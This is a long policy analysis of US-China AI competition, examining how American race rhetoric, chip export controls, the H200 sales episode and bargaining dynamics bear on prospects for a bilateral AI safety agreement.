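China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through whole economies without giving any one country a decisive victory. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Liu also points out that Beijing has not made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project on the American model would need. The lack of pooling is better evidence of Beijing's aims than its published plans are, because a government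 can leave an ambition out of a plan but would find it hard to hide the movement of so many chips.

There are signs of change in China. The Five-Year Plan of 2026 mentions AGI, although cautiously. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective, and they describe a Chinese government investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics. By October 2025, American journalists were reporting that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence. These developments do not amount to a national race for AGI, but they make the word "fiction" less accurate than when Ó hÉigeartaigh used it.

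Chinese restraint may partly reflect a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to justify betting everything on scale. If so, they might behave differently with more of both. Liu also compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI. The comparison shows a large funding gap but is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want.

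China is only seven or eight months behind the American frontier, but that isn't necessarily proof of a race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), attribute the small gap to the way knowledge about AI leaks. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, leak slowly because they depend on factories and on skills nobody has written down.

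China wants to be a leading power in AI, and some of its companies want AGI. The evidence up to November 2026 does not show the Chinese state running a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. Americans who argue for speed often assume that it is running one or soon will be.

### The case against provoking a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They think it may feel compelled to if the American narrative of a race takes hold, in which case Washington would have created the contest it feared.

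They see three dangers in such a contest. The United States might lose. The race might also lead to war, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and each side could misjudge the balance of power. A country that thought it was falling behind might hand nuclear decisions to AI or consider attacking before its rival gained a decisive advantage. Finally, both countries might rush the safety work needed to keep control of superintelligence, in which case neither would win.

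The argument about losing control of AI depends on how officials compare that risk with the risk of falling behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. The three compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Talk of a race for survival makes that gamble look reasonable because it makes second place seem catastrophic too.

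Rendall and colleagues make a stronger case that a race would be dangerous than that talk could start one. They give no example of a Chinese decision caused by American rhetoric. They also doubt that China would soon go to war over superintelligence, partly because policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This suggests that race talk could affect China by making superintelligence more believable, which has little to do with mistrust. When American officials and executives insist that it is near and will decide the balance of power, some people in Beijing may start to believe them. They could respond with a crash programme, but they would also have more reason to worry about losing control and to want limits.

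### How Beijing might read American safety proposals

Suppose the United States proposed that both countries cap the size of their training runs. If the cap preserved the American lead, the proposal could come from a sincere fear of accidents or from a wish to keep China behind. Chinese officials could not see the motive, so they would have to judge it from what else Americans do and say.

In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI rules at a Capitol Hill event with two Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation "set the global standard". An official in Beijing could reasonably take Bessent's post to mean that Washington treats safety as part of the competition. That reading is easier to reach because the AI Action Plan makes American dominance an explicit goal, and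 Amodei's entente would use military superiority to make rivals accept its terms.

Arbel and Tokson argue that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma, in which each new round of investment seems to confirm that the race is real. They call this a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Contributors to a Cambridge essay collection from June 2026 similarly argue that the framing's accuracy matters less than its ability to fulfil itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

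The mechanism is plausible, but Chinese officials have good reason to discount American rhetoric, because much of it is meant for a domestic audience. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described an "open secret" in Washington that people can get almost anything done if they attach the word China to it. Beijing employs people to study American politics, and they presumably know this too. They have little reason to treat a company's request for cheaper electricity as a statement of national strategy, though a president's own plan is harder to dismiss.

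"Dominance" is also ambiguous. David Sacks uses it to mean that most of the world buys American technology, which China would dislike but could tolerate. For Aschenbrenner it includes the power to disarm a nuclear rival. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman distinguish a general American lead in technology, the main aim in US politics, from a race to superintelligence, and argue that the first does not require the second. An American president could say openly that he seeks only the first, and would give up little by doing so. Beijing could not be sure he meant it, but he would at least have stopped announcing the aim it has most reason to fear.

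### Chinese advocates of safety limits

Samm Sacks gives the most direct account of how race talk does harm inside China. She was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, just as the White House released its AI Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the Plan, with its opening line about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

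Someone who proposes that Chinese developers slow down for tests has to answer colleagues who say that the Americans will not, and those colleagues can quote the American document. US opponents of regulation use China in the same way. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the competition works against safety rules in both countries. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that nations must give up safety oversight to win.

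But Sacks was relaying the view of one unnamed participant, who may have had reasons to blame Washington in front of an American visitor. The account is evidence that someone in the Chinese debate felt the pressure. It does not identify a Chinese safety rule that failed or was weakened because of the Plan.

Two events in 2025 suggest that the effect is not large. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced China's global AI governance plan, which asks for safe and controllable systems. Earlier that year, Chinese AI scientists and policy experts had launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, with government support, as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Chinese safety advocates could clearly still do their work. The harm Sacks reports could still be real, because the participant was talking about guardrails, and a government can endorse safety in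 a speech far more easily than it can delay its own companies' models.

American actions have hurt these people's prospects more visibly than American rhetoric has. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. The United States also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Whatever tone Washington adopts, a Chinese scientist who wants to work with American colleagues on safety can do little about either decision.

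### What Washington can still offer

The effects of race talk are clearest in the United States, where politicians cite China when they refuse to regulate AI. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the armed forces to use more AI, said moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Democrats use the argument too. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind "everywhere".

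In September 2026, as he played down calls for a slowdown, President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America would keep leading China and everyone else, according to Rendall and colleagues. They also cite a New York Times report whose headline says he claimed a smart president was all anyone needed to rein in AI. Because he sees so little need for guardrails at home, he has few to offer in a negotiation.

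Trump went further on 19 November, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he then added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", using the administration's new term for AI in general. EconoTimes reports that his target was global regulation. That narrower position would leave room for a bilateral deal with China, but opposing all robust regulation would rule out most of what such a deal might contain.

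On the same day, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that Trump also called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism. Trump evidently sees no contradiction between cooperating with China and refusing rules.

This position hinders some kinds of agreement more than others. Washington can join regular talks or an incident warning channel without regulating anyone. Shared testing requires American companies to submit their models, which some may do voluntarily. To promise China verified limits on training, however, the US government would first have to restrain its own companies. Abiri concludes that the logic of competition reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". Hine, in *AI's Great Power Paradox*, similarly doubted that the Trump administration would agree to substantive talks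 on global AI governance. The United States agreed to bilateral AI talks with China in September 2026, but Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that she was right about global rules.

The framing also makes cooperation risky for individual politicians. After the event with the Chinese scientists, conservatives accused Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, said that Beijing was running a propaganda campaign against American data centres and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". A less politically secure senator might not hold such an event.

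The race framing does not explain all of Trump's opposition to rules, though. The Biden administration took the race to AGI more seriously than Trump's has, yet it regulated AI more. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top officials "came back to China", but Biden also ordered AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. Trump revoked that order on returning to office, although his adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

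This is only one comparison, and the two administrations differ in many other ways. Trump's appointees have close ties to technology investors who dislike regulation, and Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and other technology companies gave $1 million each to his inauguration fund. Such people would probably oppose safety rules even if China had no AI industry. Arbel and Tokson allow for this, writing that the race may put real pressure on laboratories or provide "a convenient alibi". If the race is mostly an alibi, talking about it differently would do little to expand what Washington can offer.

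### Whether the words matter apart from the actions

Beijing has better evidence of American intentions than speeches. It can see which chips Washington allows Nvidia to sell, which Chinese institutes it blacklists and how much American companies spend on data centres. These signals are mixed. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite the decision to allow H200 chip sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture, and Chinese analysts can draw the same conclusion.

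Several writers who blame the United States for the rivalry emphasize its actions more than its rhetoric. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American technology controls and Chinese retaliation. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, argues that the American effort to slow Chinese companies is upending progress towards a global safety framework. If they are right, gentler language with the same controls would change little and might even look deceptive.

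China also has its own language of rivalry. The State Council announced its goal of world leadership in AI before most of the American race talk began, and the 2024 resolution made technological chokepoints a national problem. Chinese leaders did not get the idea of a contest from American rhetoric, but that rhetoric may shape what kind of contest they think they are in, such as whether it is about markets or survival.

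Fear can encourage talks as well as prevent them, and race rhetoric at the highest level has not prevented dialogue. In spring 2026, around the time Bessent posted about setting the global standard, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official AI discussions, with Bessent in the lead. In September, the month Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins, the governments agreed to hold them.

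The effect of race talk depends on what the two governments fear. If each mainly fears that the other will get ahead, it has reason to speed up and to suspect any proposed limit. Fear of accidents, terrorists or machines that nobody controls gives them something in common. Officials can hold both fears at once, and fear of falling behind may even strengthen concern about the shared dangers by getting presidents to pay attention to AI. Sarah Kreps, however, argues in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her for the idea that AI might reduce the misperceptions that lead to war.

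There appears to be no survey experiment on whether describing AI as a race reduces support for a US-China safety agreement. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by showing people in both countries the same proposal, after telling some about winning and others about shared danger, and comparing their answers. But the results would reveal little about the few officials who decide. Existing studies of speeches and documents show who talks of a race and which policies they want, but do not test whether Chinese positions harden after American leaders use such language. Claims about the size of the effect therefore rest on reasoning and anecdote.

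Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States share what it learns about keeping AI under control, without waiting for a treaty. This would be useful whichever side is right about the effects of rhetoric. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains when its rival loses control of a dangerous system, and sharing control methods would show more convincingly than softer rhetoric that US aims are limited.

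## How chip controls affect China's trust and its willingness to negotiate

If any US policy on AI has hardened Beijing against an agreement, chip controls are the most likely one. Chinese officials can dismiss an American speech as domestic politics, but the controls cost Chinese companies money and limit their computing power. The critics' argument depends on Chinese leaders seeing the controls as an attempt to hold their country back, and being less willing to negotiate about AI as a result. There is plenty of evidence that they see the controls this way. There is much less evidence that this has changed their negotiating position, and some evidence that it has not.

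### How Chinese officials and scholars read the controls

In March 2023, five months after the first broad chip controls, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". In April 2024 he told President Biden by phone that China would not sit back and watch if the United States kept trying to hold back China's high-tech development.

Chinese ministries repeat this line whenever the rules change. On 17 November 2026, the day after the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry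 similarly accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and interfering in Chinese companies' trade with other countries. Both ministries said the rule went against what Xi and Trump had agreed.

These statements show China's official position but are little evidence of how much damage a particular control does. In October 2026 the commerce ministry used almost the same language about an American order unrelated to chips, which told civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Li (李, 2026) reports in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* that the ministry then urged Washington to "make good use of" the new AI dialogue. Its November statement also asked for consultation, then threatened countermeasures.

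*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), which a research centre at China's Fudan University published in May, describes a Washington that wants revenue from Chinese customers but fears that China will catch up. It presents the partial reopening of chip sales as a compromise between these motives, not a broader softening. It also calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. This implies that Chinese negotiators will judge a safety proposal partly by what Washington does about chips, which is close to what American critics of the controls say. But the article also describes the long-term prospects for AI cooperation as promising and China as willing to talk about safety, so it apparently treats chips as a test of American intentions and not as a condition for talking.

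### Why the military explanation lost credibility

The Commerce Department said the October 2022 controls were meant to keep technology with military uses from China's armed forces and security services. Sullivan called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies, and in April 2023 he denied that it was a technology blockade. But three weeks before the controls, he had called for as large a lead as possible, so Chinese readers had two explanations for them from the same official.

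The controls covered a narrow set of technologies, but from the start exporters needed a licence to send the fastest chips to anyone in China, whether an army laboratory or an online retailer. Revisions in 2023, 2024 and November 2026 widened the rules further.

A broad export rule can still have a narrow purpose, because a rule that names only military buyers will fail if an army can buy chips through civilian dealers. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes procurement records according to which a university with deep ties to China's military bought the chips in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist. One purchase cannot show how much the Chinese military relies on American chips, but US officials cite purchases like this when they defend broad rules.

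The other reasons American officials gave probably did more to weaken the military explanation. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told NBC News that the United States must preserve its areas of dominance. According to Fudan University, he said it would be "dumb" to sell advanced technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. That reasoning would apply to any valuable technology, whether or not it had a military use.

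The US government has also charged for exemptions. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip weaker than the H200, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. It later set the price for the H200 at 25 percent. Selling exemptions makes the danger look negotiable, even though older chips do carry less military risk. A Chinese official who believed the military explanation for the controls in 2022 would have good reason by 2026 to think it was only one of the motives.

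This doubt can extend from chips to AI safety. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that China's official response was at first to treat the warnings as American hype or a pretext for denying China access. Washington had denied China access to chips on security grounds for more than three years, so the suspicion must have come easily. Lee's account is the closest thing to direct evidence for the critics' argument.

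The suspicion can also fade quickly. Lee reports that by late May, Chinese scepticism had given way to concern that American companies might build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. She thinks this gave Beijing "a real incentive" to support an agreement on misuse and crisis communication. Distrust of the United States seems to have delayed Chinese interest in a safety agreement by some weeks and then increased it, because a country that expects its rival to withhold the best defences needs rules about attacks more.

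### Retaliation in 2025

China has often answered American export controls by restricting exports of minerals. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are used in chips and weapons. The next year it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, missiles and wind turbines. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply of rare earths.

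| Date | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 April 2025 | Trump announces tariffs on most of the world, with an extra 34 percent on China | Requires export licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the Nvidia H20, which stops sales; raises tariffs on China to 145 percent | Raises tariffs on American goods to 125 percent |
| 12–13 May 2025 | Agrees in Geneva to cut tariffs for 90 days, then warns companies everywhere against using Huawei's AI chips | Agrees to the same cut, then protests that the warning undermines it |
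| Late May to July 2025 | Restricts chip-design software, then lifts the restriction and allows the H20 again | Agrees in London to speed up rare earth licences |
| 29 September 2025 | Extends its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it | – |
| 9 October 2025 | Trump threatens an extra 100 percent tariff the next day | Adds five rare earths and claims authority over foreign goods that contain small amounts of Chinese material |
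| 30 October 2025 | Suspends the September ownership rule for a year and lowers tariffs | Suspends the October controls for a year |

China's April controls were a response to tariffs. Beijing announced them two days after Trump's tariff speech and before Washington stopped sales of the H20. The October controls look much more like a response to American export policy. They came ten days after the ownership rule, which China's commerce ministry listed among its grievances when it defended the controls. But Chinese officials must have started drafting such detailed measures earlier, so the ownership rule probably affected the timing more than the content. Beijing also claimed authority over goods made abroad, copying the foreign direct product rule on which American chip controls depend.

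In the truce that Xi and Trump agreed in Busan, South Korea, each side in effect traded away its newest measure and kept most of its older policy. Washington kept the chip controls of 2022 to 2024, and Beijing kept its April licence requirement. China learned that it could make Washington suspend a new restriction by threatening the supply of something American factories needed, but it had not shown that it could get the older ones removed.

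Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, concludes in the DigiChina forum that escalating to de-escalate has become a dead end, because every control invites retaliation and companies suffer. This is a little too harsh, since the October escalation led to a truce within three weeks. He is more convincing about how long such a truce lasts. By his account, the two leaders had pledged not to take steps that the other would see as a major escalation, but they did not reaffirm the pledge at the May 2026 summit, and China says the November 2026 chip rule broke their understandings.

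None of this retaliation affected an AI agreement, but there was little AI diplomacy to disrupt in 2025. The two governments had held one official meeting on AI in 2024, and Fudan University notes that a second was never put on the agenda after Trump returned to office. China had no AI talks to cancel, so the events of 2025 cannot show whether it would have kept such talks out of its retaliation.

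### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal looks like a reply to the American chip controls. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, presents it alongside those controls and an intensifying technology race. China's commerce ministry called it routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). In the same article the trade scholar Cui Fan comes closer to admitting a link, complaining that certain countries restrict Chinese research while forcing technology out of China. He argues that the list will stop them from "cherry-picking" China's best work.

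The details suggest that Beijing was mainly worried about losing its own technology. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article by the journalist Rong Zhihui in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, traces the proposal largely to Manus, which developed a popular AI agent in China. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and blocked the sale in April 2026. Manus confirmed in August that the deal was off. After spending eight months undoing one takeover, the Chinese government had an obvious reason to write a general rule, regardless of what Washington did about chips or tariffs.

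According to Rong, the proposal would restrict exports of a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. The Biden administration used the same 10^26 threshold in its 2023 reporting order and for the model weights covered by the AI Diffusion Rule. Chinese officials would ban outright the export of some agents built for defence or critical infrastructure and of AI tools that generate malicious code.

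Under Beijing's proposed AI export controls, foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and open-source technology would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The open version of Kimi K3, for example, would be exempt even though the model has more than 2 trillion parameters. These exemptions suggest that Beijing isn't trying to punish American users, since they could still get the models they already download.

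The draft is therefore weak evidence of retaliation, although years of American controls had made such rules seem normal. It came less than a month after the two governments set up their AI dialogue and incident channel, and neither side treated it as a reason to stop. It could even help with a narrow agreement, because it would give Beijing a legal way to keep dangerous cyber tools from leaving China. The commerce ministry cited misuse and human control of AI among its reasons. But shared testing might become harder, because a Chinese developer would probably need a licence to install an unreleased model at an American laboratory.

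### What happened when Washington offered the H200

If chip controls cause Chinese distrust, relaxing them should reduce it. The United States has relaxed them twice, and both times Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in July 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. At the end of that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors, hidden features that could let an outsider track or disable a chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. In August the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark had insulted senior Chinese officials and that regulators had then moved to discourage purchases. This is the clearest reported case of American talk changing a Chinese decision, though the decision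 was about buying chips rather than AI safety.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Nvidia pays this share as an import tariff when the chips stop in the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China.

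By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten chip buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Fudan University reports that each could order up to 75,000 chips, but that no chips had arrived. On his way home from Beijing, Trump said that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to", and that it wanted to develop its own chips.

Beijing then eased its restrictions slightly. In July, officials told companies that they might buy a limited number of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for running them. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) adds that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland, to protect domestic chipmakers. By early November,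 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the three months to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At around $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, far fewer than the reported stockpile. Nvidia may have sold many more in other quarters, or the estimate from Hong Kong may be too high. Either way, known deliveries to the mainland are only in the tens of thousands, although Washington had approved up to 750,000 chips.

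Beijing may not be responsible for the final halt. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market. That phrase could refer to either government. The announcement came a day after the American rule on remote access.

### Why China did not take the offer

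Critics of the controls can argue that the controls caused China's distrust and that the offer came too late, because removing them cannot undo it. Chinese companies made more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University, and on this view Beijing will not abandon an industry it built up under pressure when the pressure eases. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to Beijing's reduced urgency about getting relief.

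China wanted to stop depending on foreign chips years before the broad US controls. Beijing set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made self-reliance in chips a national goal in 2015. Supporters of the controls can therefore argue that Washington lost little trust by imposing them and could expect to gain little by lifting them. That argument is less convincing about how urgently China pursued its goal, because Beijing let Chinese companies buy enormous numbers of Nvidia chips until Washington stopped the sales.

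Beijing's handling of the H200 fits an industrial motive better than a deep fear of the chips themselves. Officials let ByteDance train its models on 10,000 of them and told it to keep more in Hong Kong, which they would not have done if they believed Nvidia had hidden spying tools in every processor. Demand remained strong. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier, and three Chinese companies had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that the rules allow. Lee sees an argument inside the Chinese government between security hawks, who will accept American chips only as a short-term measure, and officials who want faster development. Such an argument would produce small, conditional approvals.

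The terms of the offer also make it a poor test. Fudan University argues that the American fee and the compulsory stop at a US laboratory raised fears of tampering, and that accepting them would mean recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. It says American officials confuse effect with cause when they blame Chinese reluctance. This is partly an excuse, since Beijing also resisted the H20, which didn't have to pass through a US laboratory. But Fudan is right that American policy makes China reluctant. Washington stopped the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it in July, and it barred the H200 before allowing that too. Export licences offer little reassurance when Washington can reverse them so easily, so Chinese customers have little reason to depend on American chips even when sales are allowed.

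A lasting relaxation without a fee would have been a better test, but nobody has tried one. The episode shows only that a grudging, revocable offer failed to make China trust the United States as a supplier. That trust is separate from willingness to negotiate. In May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI even though no H200s had reached their Chinese buyers. The December approval may have improved the mood, but Lee credits Mythos with at least part of the momentum, and the trade truce must have helped too.

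The suspicion of tampering matters most for verified limits on AI training, because some proposals would rely on devices in or near the chips to report how the chips are used. If Chinese officials worry about what an American laboratory might do to a chip in a routine test, they will worry far more about a chip designed to report on its owner. Years of US chip controls have made this fear easier to justify, although it would exist between any two rivals.

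### Taiwan and tariffs as sources of distrust

China has broken off talks with the United States several times in recent years, usually over Taiwan. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended talks on climate change. On 17 July 2024, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Those talks, which had begun only the previous November, dealt with dangers at least as grave as those of AI.

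Chip controls have not stopped China from negotiating with the US. Washington issued the first broad controls in October 2022, and Xi met Biden in Bali five weeks later. Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, and within a month the two leaders met in California, restored military talks and agreed to start talks on AI. In November 2026, only days before Xi was due to meet Trump, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Xi still met Trump, and at the meeting he called for coordination on AI safety.

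These are only a few cases, and governments plan summits months ahead, so a new chip rule may come too late to stop one. Beijing also gave up little by suspending nuclear arms talks in 2024. China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, has long argued that the larger powers should cut first, and had shown little enthusiasm for the talks, so Taiwan may have been a convenient reason to leave. But Beijing could have cited chip rules as a reason to leave talks too, and it has responded to those rules with mineral export restrictions and protests while continuing to talk.

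Chinese diplomats bring the controls into the AI talks. At the Geneva meeting in May 2024, they objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, according to China's foreign ministry. Such complaints leave less time to discuss safety, and a government that feels cheated over chips may offer less even if it attends. This effect is hard to measure because neither side publishes what it might otherwise have offered.

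Tariffs could affect the AI talks more directly. Bessent leads for Washington on both trade and AI, and the two countries' trade teams were already discussing AI before the May 2026 summit, Fudan University reports. Having the same people in charge makes it easier to exchange concessions between trade and AI, but also easier for a tariff dispute to use up the time and goodwill meant for AI.

China's grievances over chips and Taiwan also partly overlap. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS points out in the DigiChina forum that buying the H200 would tie China more closely to factories in Taiwan. He suspects Beijing could more easily excuse a temporary dependence on Nvidia than one on an island it claims as its own. In the same forum, Feifei Hung describes Trump using arms sales to Taiwan as leverage over China. Judging by the record since 2022, a large new arms package for Taiwan would endanger the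 AI dialogue more than another chip rule would.

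## When a lead gives bargaining power and when it does not

A government may join talks and still reject every deal on offer. Supporters of a US lead expect it to win better terms from China, and many also expect it to make China sign deals that China would otherwise reject. A simple bargaining model supports the claim about better terms, but whether a lead makes China sign depends on how much China distrusts the United States, how dangerous a race seems, and whether the lead is growing or shrinking.

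### The bargain without distrust

Suppose the United States and China race to build superintelligence. The winner gets a prize worth 100 points and the loser gets nothing. The race has a 30 percent chance of ending in a disaster, such as losing control of AI, that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise the United States wins with probability p, which is 0.5 when the two countries are level and rises as the United States pulls ahead. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

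Suppose the prize is worth V = 100 points, the chance of disaster is r = 0.3, and p is the chance that the United States wins the race if there is no disaster. Racing is then worth (1 − r)pV to the United States and (1 − r)(1 − p)V to China. These are their disagreement payoffs, meaning what each expects without a deal. They add up to 70 for any value of p, because the risk of disaster reduces the prize's expected value by 30 points. An agreement that removed the risk would recover those 30 points, or rV. If the two governments share this gain equally, a common assumption in bargaining theory, each gets its disagreement payoff plus 15. In practice, a larger share might mean a higher limit on training runs, more say over the rules or more of the economic benefits.

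At p = 0.5, racing is worth 35 to each country, and an agreement splits the prize 50/50. At p = 0.8, racing is worth 56 to the United States and 14 to China, and the split is 71/29. In both cases each country gets 15 points more from the agreement than from racing, so the lead changes the terms of a bargain but not whether one exists. The political scientist James Fearon made the same argument about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is costly, there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. This example does not support Bessent's doubt that the two countries would be talking if China were ahead, since a leading China would have the same 15 points to gain.

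But unequal terms can be hard to agree on. A testing standard usually applies to both countries or to neither, and a Chinese leader would struggle to defend a treaty that openly allowed America larger models. If only equal terms are available, the United States gets 50 points from an agreement and expects 70 × p from racing, so it refuses once p exceeds about 0.71. A large lead then prevents an agreement that a smaller lead would have allowed.

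China would have good reason to make up the difference in some other way. At p = 0.8, it gets 50 points from equal terms and 14 from racing. It could offer the United States concessions on trade or minerals worth between 6 and 36 points, and both countries would still gain. Linkage can rescue a deal in this case, with the country that is behind making the concessions.

Trump's conduct roughly fits the case of equal terms. In September 2026 he agreed with Xi on an alert system for AI incidents, which would barely slow America in a race. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was unwilling to go much further on safety rules because he did not want to risk the American lead. His dislike of regulation at home would explain his reluctance equally well.

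The cut-off of 0.71 is sensitive to beliefs about the danger of racing and the cost of losing.

| Assumptions | The US refuses equal terms when p is above |
| --- | --- |
| 30 percent risk of disaster, which is worth 0 to both | 0.71 |
| 10 percent risk | 0.56 |
| 50 percent risk | It never refuses |
| 30 percent risk, and each side counts disaster as a loss of 100 | It never refuses |
| 30 percent risk, but the loser still gets 30 and the winner 70 | It never refuses |

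Modest changes in how dangerous a government thinks racing is, or in how much worse it considers disaster than defeat, matter more than large changes in the lead. A US government that thinks racing is fairly safe will refuse equal terms even if its lead is small, while one that considers disaster far worse than defeat will accept them even if it is sure to win. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which a leading state and a trailing one each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level and fear catastrophe too little, both race. When the gap is wider, the leader may pause, but the trailing state sees a small chance to overtake it and keeps racing. A joint pause becomes stable only if both think losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning.

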